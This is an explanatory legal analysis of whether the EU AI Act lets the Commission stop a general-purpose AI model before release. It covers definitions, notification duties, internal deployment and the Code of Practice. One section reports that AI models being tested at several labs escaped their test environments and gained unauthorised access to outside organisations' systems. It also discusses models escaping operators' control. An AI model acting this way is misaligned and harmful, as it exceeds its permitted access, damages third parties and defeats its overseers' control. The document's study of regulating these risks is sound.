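# Can the EU AI Act Stop a General-Purpose AI Model Before Release?

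## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the kinds of pre-market control

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not require a company to get official approval before it releases a general-purpose AI model, the kind of model that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company does its own safety work and decides when to release the model. If the model is large enough, the company also tells the European Commission, the EU's executive, about it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, request that a company restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines. Rules that the Commission adopted itself also give it an emergency power to keep a model off the market, but it is disputed whether the Commission could lawfully adopt them.

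So the Act cannot stop a model by withholding approval, but the Commission may be able to stop one by emergency order. Stan (2026) announced the new powers the day after they took effect, under the headline *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The headline is a defensible description of what the Commission might do to one particular model, but it would mislead as a description of what happens to models generally, because a company can put a model on sale in Europe without any official having looked at it.

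### Models and systems

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to the chronology at European Sources Online, negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, the European Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024, and the Council, made up of national ministers, followed on 21 May. The original proposal dealt only with AI systems. Negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models later, and it still reads as an addition in the finished law.

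An AI system is a working software product that infers from its input how to produce a prediction, text, a recommendation or a decision. A model is the trained component inside such a product. ChatGPT, with its interface, filters and user accounts, is a system, and the large language model that writes its answers is a model. One model can be used in thousands of systems made by companies other than its developer.

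The Act regulates AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts them into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and apps that generate fake nude images of real people. The next covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The lower two levels carry light duties or none. By contrast, the duties for a general-purpose model apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use, according to the Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

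*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law) offer a rough guide. A model should normally count if it has at least a billion parameters, the values adjusted during training, and its developer trained it on a large amount of data. A model that handles only text or only images can also qualify.

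Extra duties apply to a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Commission gives the examples of a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and a model that acts autonomously and escapes its operators' control. *Article 51*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website about the Act, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

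The first route would be hard to apply if someone had to measure every model's capabilities, so Article 51 adds a presumption. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations), unless its provider shows otherwise. A chip that performs 10^15 of these operations a second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips running together would need just under twelve days. In 2025, the Commission estimated the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros. The second route exists because computation is only an approximate measure of capability. It allows a model trained with less computation to be included because of, for example, its number of users or the tools it can operate.

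### Providers and the AI Office

The Act places these duties on the provider. For models, the provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or for free. Placing a model on the market means, in short, supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. A university or a public authority can be a provider. So can a company in California or Hangzhou with no office in Europe, because the duties depend on supply to the EU market. A firm that fine-tunes another firm's model may in some cases become the provider of a new one.

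The AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, is part of the Commission and has no legal personality of its own. Under Article 3, the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission, so a decision by the Office is a Commission decision, and a provider challenging it would sue the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models.

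That leaves little room for stricter national rules. The first recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the law as a way to keep AI products moving freely across borders, and rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. The recital refers to systems, but a French or Dutch licence for models would probably face the same objection and also conflict with the Commission's exclusive competence. Any check of models before release under AI law in Europe would fall to the Commission, which may not have enough staff to do it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by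 2030.

### Two kinds of regulation

EU law uses the word "regulation" for two rather different things, and the quarrel over the emergency power comes down to the difference.

The AI Act is a legislative act, adopted by Parliament and the Council, which can together create any new duties and powers the EU treaties allow. The Commission alone adopts implementing regulations, without a vote in Parliament. It may do so only where a legislative act gives it the task of settling certain details, and it first submits the draft to a committee of officials from the member states. An implementing regulation can therefore set out how an existing power works, but it cannot add a power that the legislative act does not grant.

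On 8 July 2026 the presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and postponed parts of it. On 20 July the Commission adopted *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Its legal basis is Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which allow the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine.

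Most of its content is what one would expect from such a basis. It covers the technical access that evaluators may demand, the independence of outside experts, and a minimum of 21 days for a provider to answer preliminary findings. Article 5(3) is the exception. It allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings, including preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission was entitled to write this if it is a procedural detail of powers already in the Act, but only Parliament and Council could have created a new power.

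A third instrument, the delegated act, lets the Commission amend certain technical parts of the Act, including the 10^25 threshold. Parliament and Council can each veto such an amendment within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can thus widen or narrow the group of models with systemic risk without new legislation. It could not introduce an approval requirement this way, because Article 51 lets it adjust only the thresholds, benchmarks and indicators that determine which models belong to the group.

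### The timetable

The Act became law in one go but applies in stages. The dates below include the changes that the Digital Omnibus made.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
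| 10 August 2026 | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems defined by their use, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems that are, or are safety parts of, regulated products such as medical devices |

For a year, model providers had duties that nobody could enforce. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, the chapter on models applied from August 2025, but Article 101, on fines for model providers, and the Commission's investigative powers applied only from the general starting date a year later. According to Christoph, the AI Office could engage with providers informally in the meantime and could compel them afterwards. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers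 from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began.

The 2027 deadline applies to older models. A provider that released a model in the spring of 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, while a model it released that autumn had to comply from its first day on the market. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months for those defined by their use and by twelve months for those tied to regulated products. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

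### Five kinds of control before sale

People who call for "pre-market control" of AI, or warn against it, may mean quite different arrangements. EU law contains at least five, ranging from a letter to the authorities to a ban that only the authorities can lift. Three questions help to tell them apart: what happens if the authority doesn't respond, who has to prove what, and who decides.

Notification is the lightest kind of pre-market control. The maker tells the authority that a product exists or is coming, and can proceed without a reply. If the authority objects, it has to find a legal ground for acting and prove its case, usually while the product is already on sale.

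Notification with a standstill adds a waiting period, as in EU merger control. Under Regulation 139/2004, companies planning a merger above certain sizes must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal while it reviews it. The Commission has 25 working days for a first examination and normally another 90 for an in-depth one, and both periods can be extended. Companies that go ahead too early risk a fine of up to 10 per cent of their turnover. But if the Commission lets its deadline pass without a decision, the law treats the merger as cleared. In practice the Commission seldom misses a deadline, and it can suspend the deadline when information is missing, so this rule mainly puts pressure on officials to decide. The Commission also bears the burden of proof. In *CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that it must show that a merger is more likely than not to harm competition.

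Under self-assessment, the maker checks its own product against the law's requirements before sale, signs a declaration that the product complies, and affixes the CE mark. No authority receives an application, so an authority's silence neither approves nor blocks the product. The maker must draw up a technical file and produce it if inspectors ask for it, but until then the maker alone judges whether its product complies.

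Where the law requires a certificate from an outside body, that body, rather than the maker, judges whether the product meets the requirements, and the maker may not sell the product without the certificate. EU product law calls these organisations "notified bodies" because a member state examines each one and then notifies the Commission that it is competent. Many are private companies, and the maker pays them. For AI systems, the provider can generally choose among the notified bodies, which is convenient for the provider but may make the checks less rigorous.

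Prior authorisation is the strictest kind of pre-market control. It is illegal to sell the product until a public authority approves it, and the applicant must supply the evidence that justifies approval. If the authority never answers, the product stays off the market. Medicines and new aircraft designs are the best-known examples.

| Kind of control | If the authority stays silent | Who must prove what | Who decides on release |
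|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The maker may sell | The authority must prove a breach | The maker |
| Notification with standstill | The maker may go ahead once the period ends | In merger control, the authority must prove likely harm | The authority, if it acts in time |
| Maker's own assessment | Silence has no effect | The maker must document compliance | The maker |
| Outside body's certificate | No certificate, no sale | The maker must satisfy the outside body | The outside body, often a private company |
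| Prior authorisation | The maker may not sell | The maker must satisfy the authority | The public authority |

A scheme's name is a poor guide to the kind of control it imposes. EU law on services, for instance, generally treats a licence application as granted if the authority does not answer in time, so the licence works like a standstill. A standstill can also come close to prior authorisation if its clock starts only when the authority declares the file complete and officials keep asking for more information.

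The emergency power in Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation is not prior authorisation by any of these tests, because the provider may release its model if the Commission does nothing. To issue an order, the Commission must identify an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first inspection. The burden lies with the authority throughout, as it does under simple notification, but the order differs in that the Commission might issue it before the release.

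### A check for high-risk systems, none for models

The Act calls a check before sale a conformity assessment, and it uses the term only for high-risk AI systems. Article 3 defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that such a system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. The CE mark is also limited to high-risk systems. Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, has no equivalent of the conformity assessment or the CE mark.

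*Article 43*, also in the Commission's online edition, divides assessments between providers and notified bodies. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, education and credit, the provider does the assessment without a notified body. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical norms that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request) or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body. AI inside products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

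A provider of a general-purpose model faces none of this. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission can receive the notice long before release. But the trigger is the amount of computation, not the release date, and no waiting period follows. Under the three tests, this is the simplest form of notification.

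Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks. This slightly resembles a maker's own assessment, but the provider signs no declaration of conformity and has no detailed list of product requirements to test the model against. It can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that sets out how to meet the duties, but doing so does not amount to clearance. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice grant no presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that makers of other products get from following harmonised standards.

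The Act's checks before sale can look out of proportion to the risk. Suppose a company trains a very powerful model and builds on it a tool that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces. The tool is a high-risk biometric system, so once the rules for such systems apply in December 2027, it will need a conformity assessment before sale, with a notified body if the company has not applied the necessary standards. Under Article 75(1e), which the Digital Omnibus added, the Commission will be responsible for any outside assessment because the same company made both the model and the system, and the notified body will act on the Commission's behalf. The Commission will thus be in charge of a check before sale for the emotion reader but will have none for the model underneath, which might be able to do far more harm.

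One reason for this, though perhaps not a sufficient one, is that conformity assessment checks whether a product is fit for its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no such purpose. Assessors can test a recruitment tool for bias against women, but it is much less clear which tests would show that a general-purpose model is safe for every possible use.

The EU's arrangements for assessing high-risk AI systems are also not ready to cover models. Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules largely because the standards were late and the national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were not in place. Certifying or authorising models would require assessors and agreed tests, which the EU is still putting in place for recruitment software and face recognition, and models are harder to assess than either.

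## When a model counts as placed on the EU market

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place those models on the EU market. How early the Commission can act against a model therefore depends on what counts as placing it on the market. The Act takes the phrase from EU law on ordinary products such as toys and machines, where it usually means that a finished object leaves the factory for a buyer. AI models have no such clear moment, because developers use them in-house for months, give selected customers early access, and keep changing them after release.

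### The definitions

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first making available of a model on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or for free. A company therefore places a model on the market only once, but may make it available many times, to each new customer and through each reseller.

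The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission reads these terms. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines lists several ways to place a model on the market, none of which requires a sale or a public launch: through an API (a connection that lets a customer's software call the model), as a download, through a cloud service, or inside an application.

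The guidelines also add a training compute threshold to the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), which has none. The Commission will normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The compute threshold is only indicative. A model trained with ten times as much computation falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech.

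It is uncertain how far Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, a phrase that the article lacks. If engineers are still testing a model but also use it to write the company's commercial software, the article's wording might exclude the model, but the recital's would not.

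Article 2, which sets the scope of the whole Act, contains two further exclusions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, including the provider's own use in the EU. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

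If the research exemption in Article 2(6) covered all AI research, it would remove a great deal from the Act, because developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the exemption is narrow. Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo draws the boundary by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats scaling up production as product development. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, but not a model that improves the company's training methods.

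The analogy to chemicals law is loose, as Pistillo admits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. But the words "specifically" and "sole" are probably enough to decide most cases without the analogy. A company that trained a general-purpose model in order to sell it later did not develop it only for science, however its researchers use it in the meantime.

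### The life cycle of a model

Some of the Act's duties concern the period before release, although these exclusions suggest that the Act begins at release. The European Commission acknowledged this in its question-and-answer document in early 2025. These duties include notifying the Commission about a large training run and assessing risks that may stem from a model's development.

The Commission addresses this by treating a model as having a life cycle. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rules, reports the Commission's view that the cycle begins with the large pre-training run and continues through all later development and use. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires general abilities from a huge body of data. The Commission repeated this view to Soares in September 2026, adding that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks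 lasts until the provider retires the model (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

There are still two ways to reconcile the life cycle with the research exclusions. On the narrower reading, once a company places a model on the market, the Commission can examine how the company behaved during training, but a company that abandons a model before release has no duties for it. On the wider reading, the duties bind a developer during training if it intends to release the model. The Commission's question-and-answer document supports the wider reading, since it describes some duties as applying to models "intended for, but prior to" placing on the market.

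The choice of reading affects whether the Commission could act in October against a model due for release in December. The notification duty is the best argument for the wider reading, because requiring notice before a model reaches a threshold makes little sense if the duty begins only on the release date. But the plain wording of Article 3(63) supports the narrower reading, since it excludes models still in development from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The guidelines cannot settle this conflict because they have less legal force than the article.

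### Previews, foreign releases, open weights and updates

Suppose a developer gives twelve European banks three months' access to a new model before its public launch. Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of customers and applies whether or not they pay. If the banks use the model in their business, the developer very probably places it on the market the day the first bank gains access.

The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, treats pre-production units handed over for testing as still in the manufacturing stage. The developer could therefore argue that the banks are only helping to test the model. That argument would work for outside experts who use a model only to look for faults in it. It would be much weaker for a bank that runs its customer correspondence through the model, and labelling the release "preview" or "beta" should make no difference. A staged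 release can therefore trigger the Act's duties before the public has heard of the model.

A developer that releases a model only in the United States has not placed it on the EU market, but the answer is less clear if someone else brings the model in. For example, a Californian developer might supply only American customers, one of which builds the model into accounting software that it sells in Spain. The Future of Life Institute thinks the developer could then count as having placed its model on the EU market, because recital 97 applies the rules to models that form part of an AI system. It adds that this reading has yet to be confirmed in practice.

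PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that, under the guidelines, the original developer likewise remains responsible for the model unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. If it does, the guidelines treat the company that brings the model into the EU as the provider, which an accounting firm might not expect.

Article 2(1)(c) also extends the Act to some suppliers and users abroad when people in the EU use the output, but it mentions only AI systems, not models. If an American consultancy uses a model unavailable in Europe to write a report for a Spanish client, that alone does not bring the model's developer under the chapter on general-purpose models. A developer that wants to avoid or postpone the Act's duties for a new model can therefore launch it elsewhere and forbid its use in the EU.

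The same definition applies to open release. A developer that posts a model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone in the EU to download supplies the model there, even if it charges nothing. A university or charity may also meet the requirement of commercial activity because, as Pistillo notes, non-profit bodies can act commercially under the Blue Guide, depending on how regularly they supply a product and with what intentions.

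Releasing open weights is also nearly irreversible, because a company can switch off an API but cannot recover copies from other people's computers. The Commission's question-and-answer document infers that providers of open models with systemic risk may need to assess and reduce the risks before release, because some safeguards are hard to apply afterwards.

Some developers use licences to keep open weights out of Europe. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, withholds rights from individuals and companies based in the EU. But it allows Europeans to use products that others build on those models, so it is doubtful whether the licence excludes EU distribution clearly enough for the guidelines.

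Updates raise another problem, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development. If a provider trains an existing model further and releases the result as an update, then on this reading it has not placed a new model on the market, though it must keep its documents and risk assessment up to date. For ordinary goods, by contrast, the Blue Guide applies "placing on the market" to each individual item, so a toaster that leaves the factory next year must meet next year's rules even if its design is ten years old.

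A model that starts from a new pre-training run is presumably a new model. Version numbers don't reliably distinguish new models from updates, since a company can give a new model a decimal version number or an update a new whole number, and outsiders often cannot tell which one they have.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model exactly at the systemic-risk threshold, that means more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Few firms that adapt a model for their own customers will use nearly that much.

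The Commission's view of updates also affects research. Articles 3(63) and 2(8) exclude work on a model from the Act until its developer places the model on the market. If an experimental version counts as the same model as the one already on the market, the exclusion no longer applies. It is hard to see how the Commission could treat the two versions as one model for documentation but not for the exclusion, though developers would surely object that this exposes almost all their testing to the Act.

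### Use inside the company

According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Some models never leave the company that made them. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. The recital exempts a model from the duties if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk are "always" subject to the relevant duties.

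A developer does not take on duties under the Act by using its own small general-purpose model to summarise internal meetings. The duties would apply if the model also became essential to a service, as it may if it answers customers' complaints, or if it affected people's rights, as it does if it ranks job applicants. If the model has systemic risk, using it to summarise meetings could be enough for the duties to apply.

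The recital justifies the difference by citing the "potential significantly negative effects" of the larger models. The exemption for internal use is based on the assumption that a company that keeps a model to itself bears most of the consequences. That is reasonable for a meeting summariser but not for a model that might escape its operators' control, because such a model can do damage outside the company even if it has never had a customer.

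Internal use of a model may even be more dangerous than use by customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often give their own staff "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which an ordinary customer's chatbot cannot do. Pistillo adds that if the Act covered internal AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would cover a company's weaker models and miss its most capable ones.

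Relying on recital 97 is open to serious objections, though. The Court of Justice held in Case 215/88 that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. The rule here is Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers that place models on the market or put *systems* into service. It does not mention putting *models* into service, so a company could argue that a model it supplies only to its own employees is never placed on the market.

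Pistillo offers two answers. The first is to read "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity" broadly, to include use in the provider's own business, but he concedes that this would erase most of the difference between the Act's two terms. The second, more persuasive answer is that a model can do little useful work until a developer builds it into a system with tools and permissions. When the developer puts that system into service, he argues, recital 97 merely explains what Article 2 already implies. This answer still relies on the recital to extend the argument from the system to the model.

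Geography also limits the argument, because Article 3(11) refers to a provider's own use *in the Union*. If engineers in a company's Dublin office use an internal coding agent, the company puts it into service in the EU. If only engineers in San Francisco use it, that is much harder to argue, so a company could avoid the question by denying its European staff access to the agent.

The word "always" is also too strong, because the recital's next sentence excludes models used before release for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model. Such models therefore cannot be general-purpose models with systemic risk. The most plausible reading is that the Act covers a highly capable model in regular internal use in the EU, but not one that is still purely experimental. Much of the staff's work at an AI research company could fit either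 description.

Even where the Act applies to internal use of a model, the Commission may not find out about that use. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use creates no customer complaints or press reviews. The Code of Practice requires a provider to submit a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market, but for internal systems the main document is the company's general safety framework.

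### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Soares, Google reported on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The rules on systemic risk exist to prevent this kind of harm, and these incidents happened during testing, which the research exclusions appear to cover.

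Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays its account that the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information.

The argument for the exclusion is that the developers were testing, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. The definitions support him, because placing on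 the market and putting into service both require someone to supply something, and OpenAI did not supply a model to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not fit the accidental break-in at Hugging Face well, even though the systems involved were real. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This definition suggests the odd result that a planned trial with volunteers would fall under the Act while an unplanned attack on strangers would not.

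The Commission's public position depends on a model's effects. An official told Euronews anonymously, in remarks that Bot Mutiny also quotes, that the Commission will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

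This argument is a strong reason to want regulation, but it is weaker as a reading of the Act because, under Article 2, coverage depends on whether a provider supplied a model on the EU market, not on whether the model had effects there. The comparison with a virus is also less helpful than it seems, because laws on dangerous pathogens regulate the laboratory itself, whereas the AI Act mainly regulates the product, apart from its duties on systemic risk.

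Those duties provide a better argument, because the Commission would not have to claim that an escape is a kind of sale. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The reasoning is presumably that both companies are already providers, since they sell models with systemic risk in the EU. Article 55 requires such providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the development of their models, and the Commission dates this duty from pre-training. A developer that tests a hacking-capable model in an environment the model can leave has arguably failed in that duty before anything escapes.

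The argument's weak point is that the duty concerns particular models, and providing one model does not obviously make a company answerable under the Act for every other model it has. The argument's strength therefore depends largely on what the companies were testing. If it was a new version of a model already on the market, the argument is fairly strong, because the Commission treats updates as part of an existing model's life cycle. If it was a new model meant for release, the Commission has to rely on the wider reading of the development duties.

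The hardest case is a model that the company never meant to release, and the Hugging Face incident seems to have involved one. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She argues that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't cover what they keep in-house. For this model, the Commission would probably have to rely on recital 97 and show that OpenAI's staff used it in the EU for more than research. The Commission may have to ask OpenAI whether they did.

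Legal opinion outside the companies is divided. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers against a model that a company is still testing. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the powers are adequate and that the Office mainly lacks political backing, staff and expertise. Yet when he describes the power to restrict or recall dangerous models, he refers to models "placed on the EU market", and it is disputed whether a model still in testing meets that condition.

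Soares reports that, in an earlier case, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act. In that incident, in May, models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Act required a report, it applied to at least some consequences of a test. The Commission can hardly take a different position on the Hugging Face case, although a court would not have to agree with it in either case.

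The timing may also make it harder for the Commission to fine OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August. The duties already applied, so the breach could still have been an infringement. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place, and a company facing a fine would certainly raise this. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor containment continued after 2 August.

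As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's report of 4 December, writes that it was preparing to do so and could begin that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If investigations lead to fines and the companies challenge them, the EU courts will have to decide how far the Act applies to testing. Their ruling would probably come some years after the models have become obsolete.

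## What developers must do before releasing a model

A developer that plans to release a highly capable model in the EU has several duties to meet first, whatever the courts decide about testing. The earliest, notifying the AI Office, can fall due before training begins. The Office therefore tends to learn about a model early, but it may not see the safety evidence until release day or even three weeks later. The developer does not have to wait for the Office to reply at any stage.

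### Notice of a large training run

Under *Article 52* (European Commission edition), the two weeks for notifying the Commission will usually start before a model reaches the 10^25 threshold, because most developers plan ahead before spending tens of millions of euros on computing. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate reaches the threshold. Providers whose estimate falls short have to keep tracking the compute they use.

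Developers have to count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (material that one model produces for another to learn from), as well as for the main training run. Discarded data counts too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Computation used to test the model does not. Suppose a main run takes 8 × 10^24 operations, a fifth below the threshold, and synthetic data and fine-tuning add another 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, even though its developer planned it as an ordinary one.

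The notice contains little more than the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it. The provider need not say when it will release the model or what the model might be able to do, and it may not know yet. According to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice helps the AI Office anticipate a release and lets the provider start talking to the Office early.

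A provider can argue in the same notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size, for instance because it expects the model to score well below the leading ones. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because in its view the provider of a dangerous model must still manage the model's risks, however good the safeguards are. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a reply. The reply settles whether the extra duties still apply, but it is not a permission to release the model.

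If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model anyway and, according to its guidelines, may also impose a fine. The Future of Life Institute also reads Article 101 as allowing this fine, because the article covers infringements of "the relevant provisions" of the Act and does not single out the safety rules.

### Documents, tests and safeguards

*Article 53* of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the model's size, to prepare technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and to give information to companies that build the model into their own products. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the technical documentation and the information for other companies.

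The AI Office would learn most about a model from its technical documentation, but the provider only has to hand that over on request. The provider must publish the training summary no later than the day it places the model on the EU market, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025). The summary lists, among other things, the websites that the developer scraped most heavily, which will be more useful to publishers than to people concerned about biological weapons.

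*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

Article 55 does not specify when developers must evaluate a model, but *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's edition, calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The article supports this timing, because a company that tested a model only after release would struggle to explain how it had assessed the risks of placing it on the market.

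The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. If a company's new filters halve the chance that its model helps someone make a nerve agent, Article 55 provides no figure or test for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

### The Code's stopping rule

The Code of Practice deals with this gap by prescribing a procedure and leaving the answer to the company. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months, and published the final version on 10 July 2025. Two chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, the *Safety & Security Chapter* (available on the Future of Life Institute's website), is for providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would be in that group.

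A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for managing these risks. For each main risk, the company defines tiers of danger based on what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that its model has not reached. For cyber-attacks, one tier might be a model that can break into a small firm's network with human help, and the next a model that can break into a power grid without help. The company describes in advance the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. It also states whether anyone outside the company, including a government, has a say in its decisions to proceed, though the Code does not require that anyone does.

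Before release, the signatory carries out a full assessment of the particular model. It must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

The developer adds any other systemic risks it identifies, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate".

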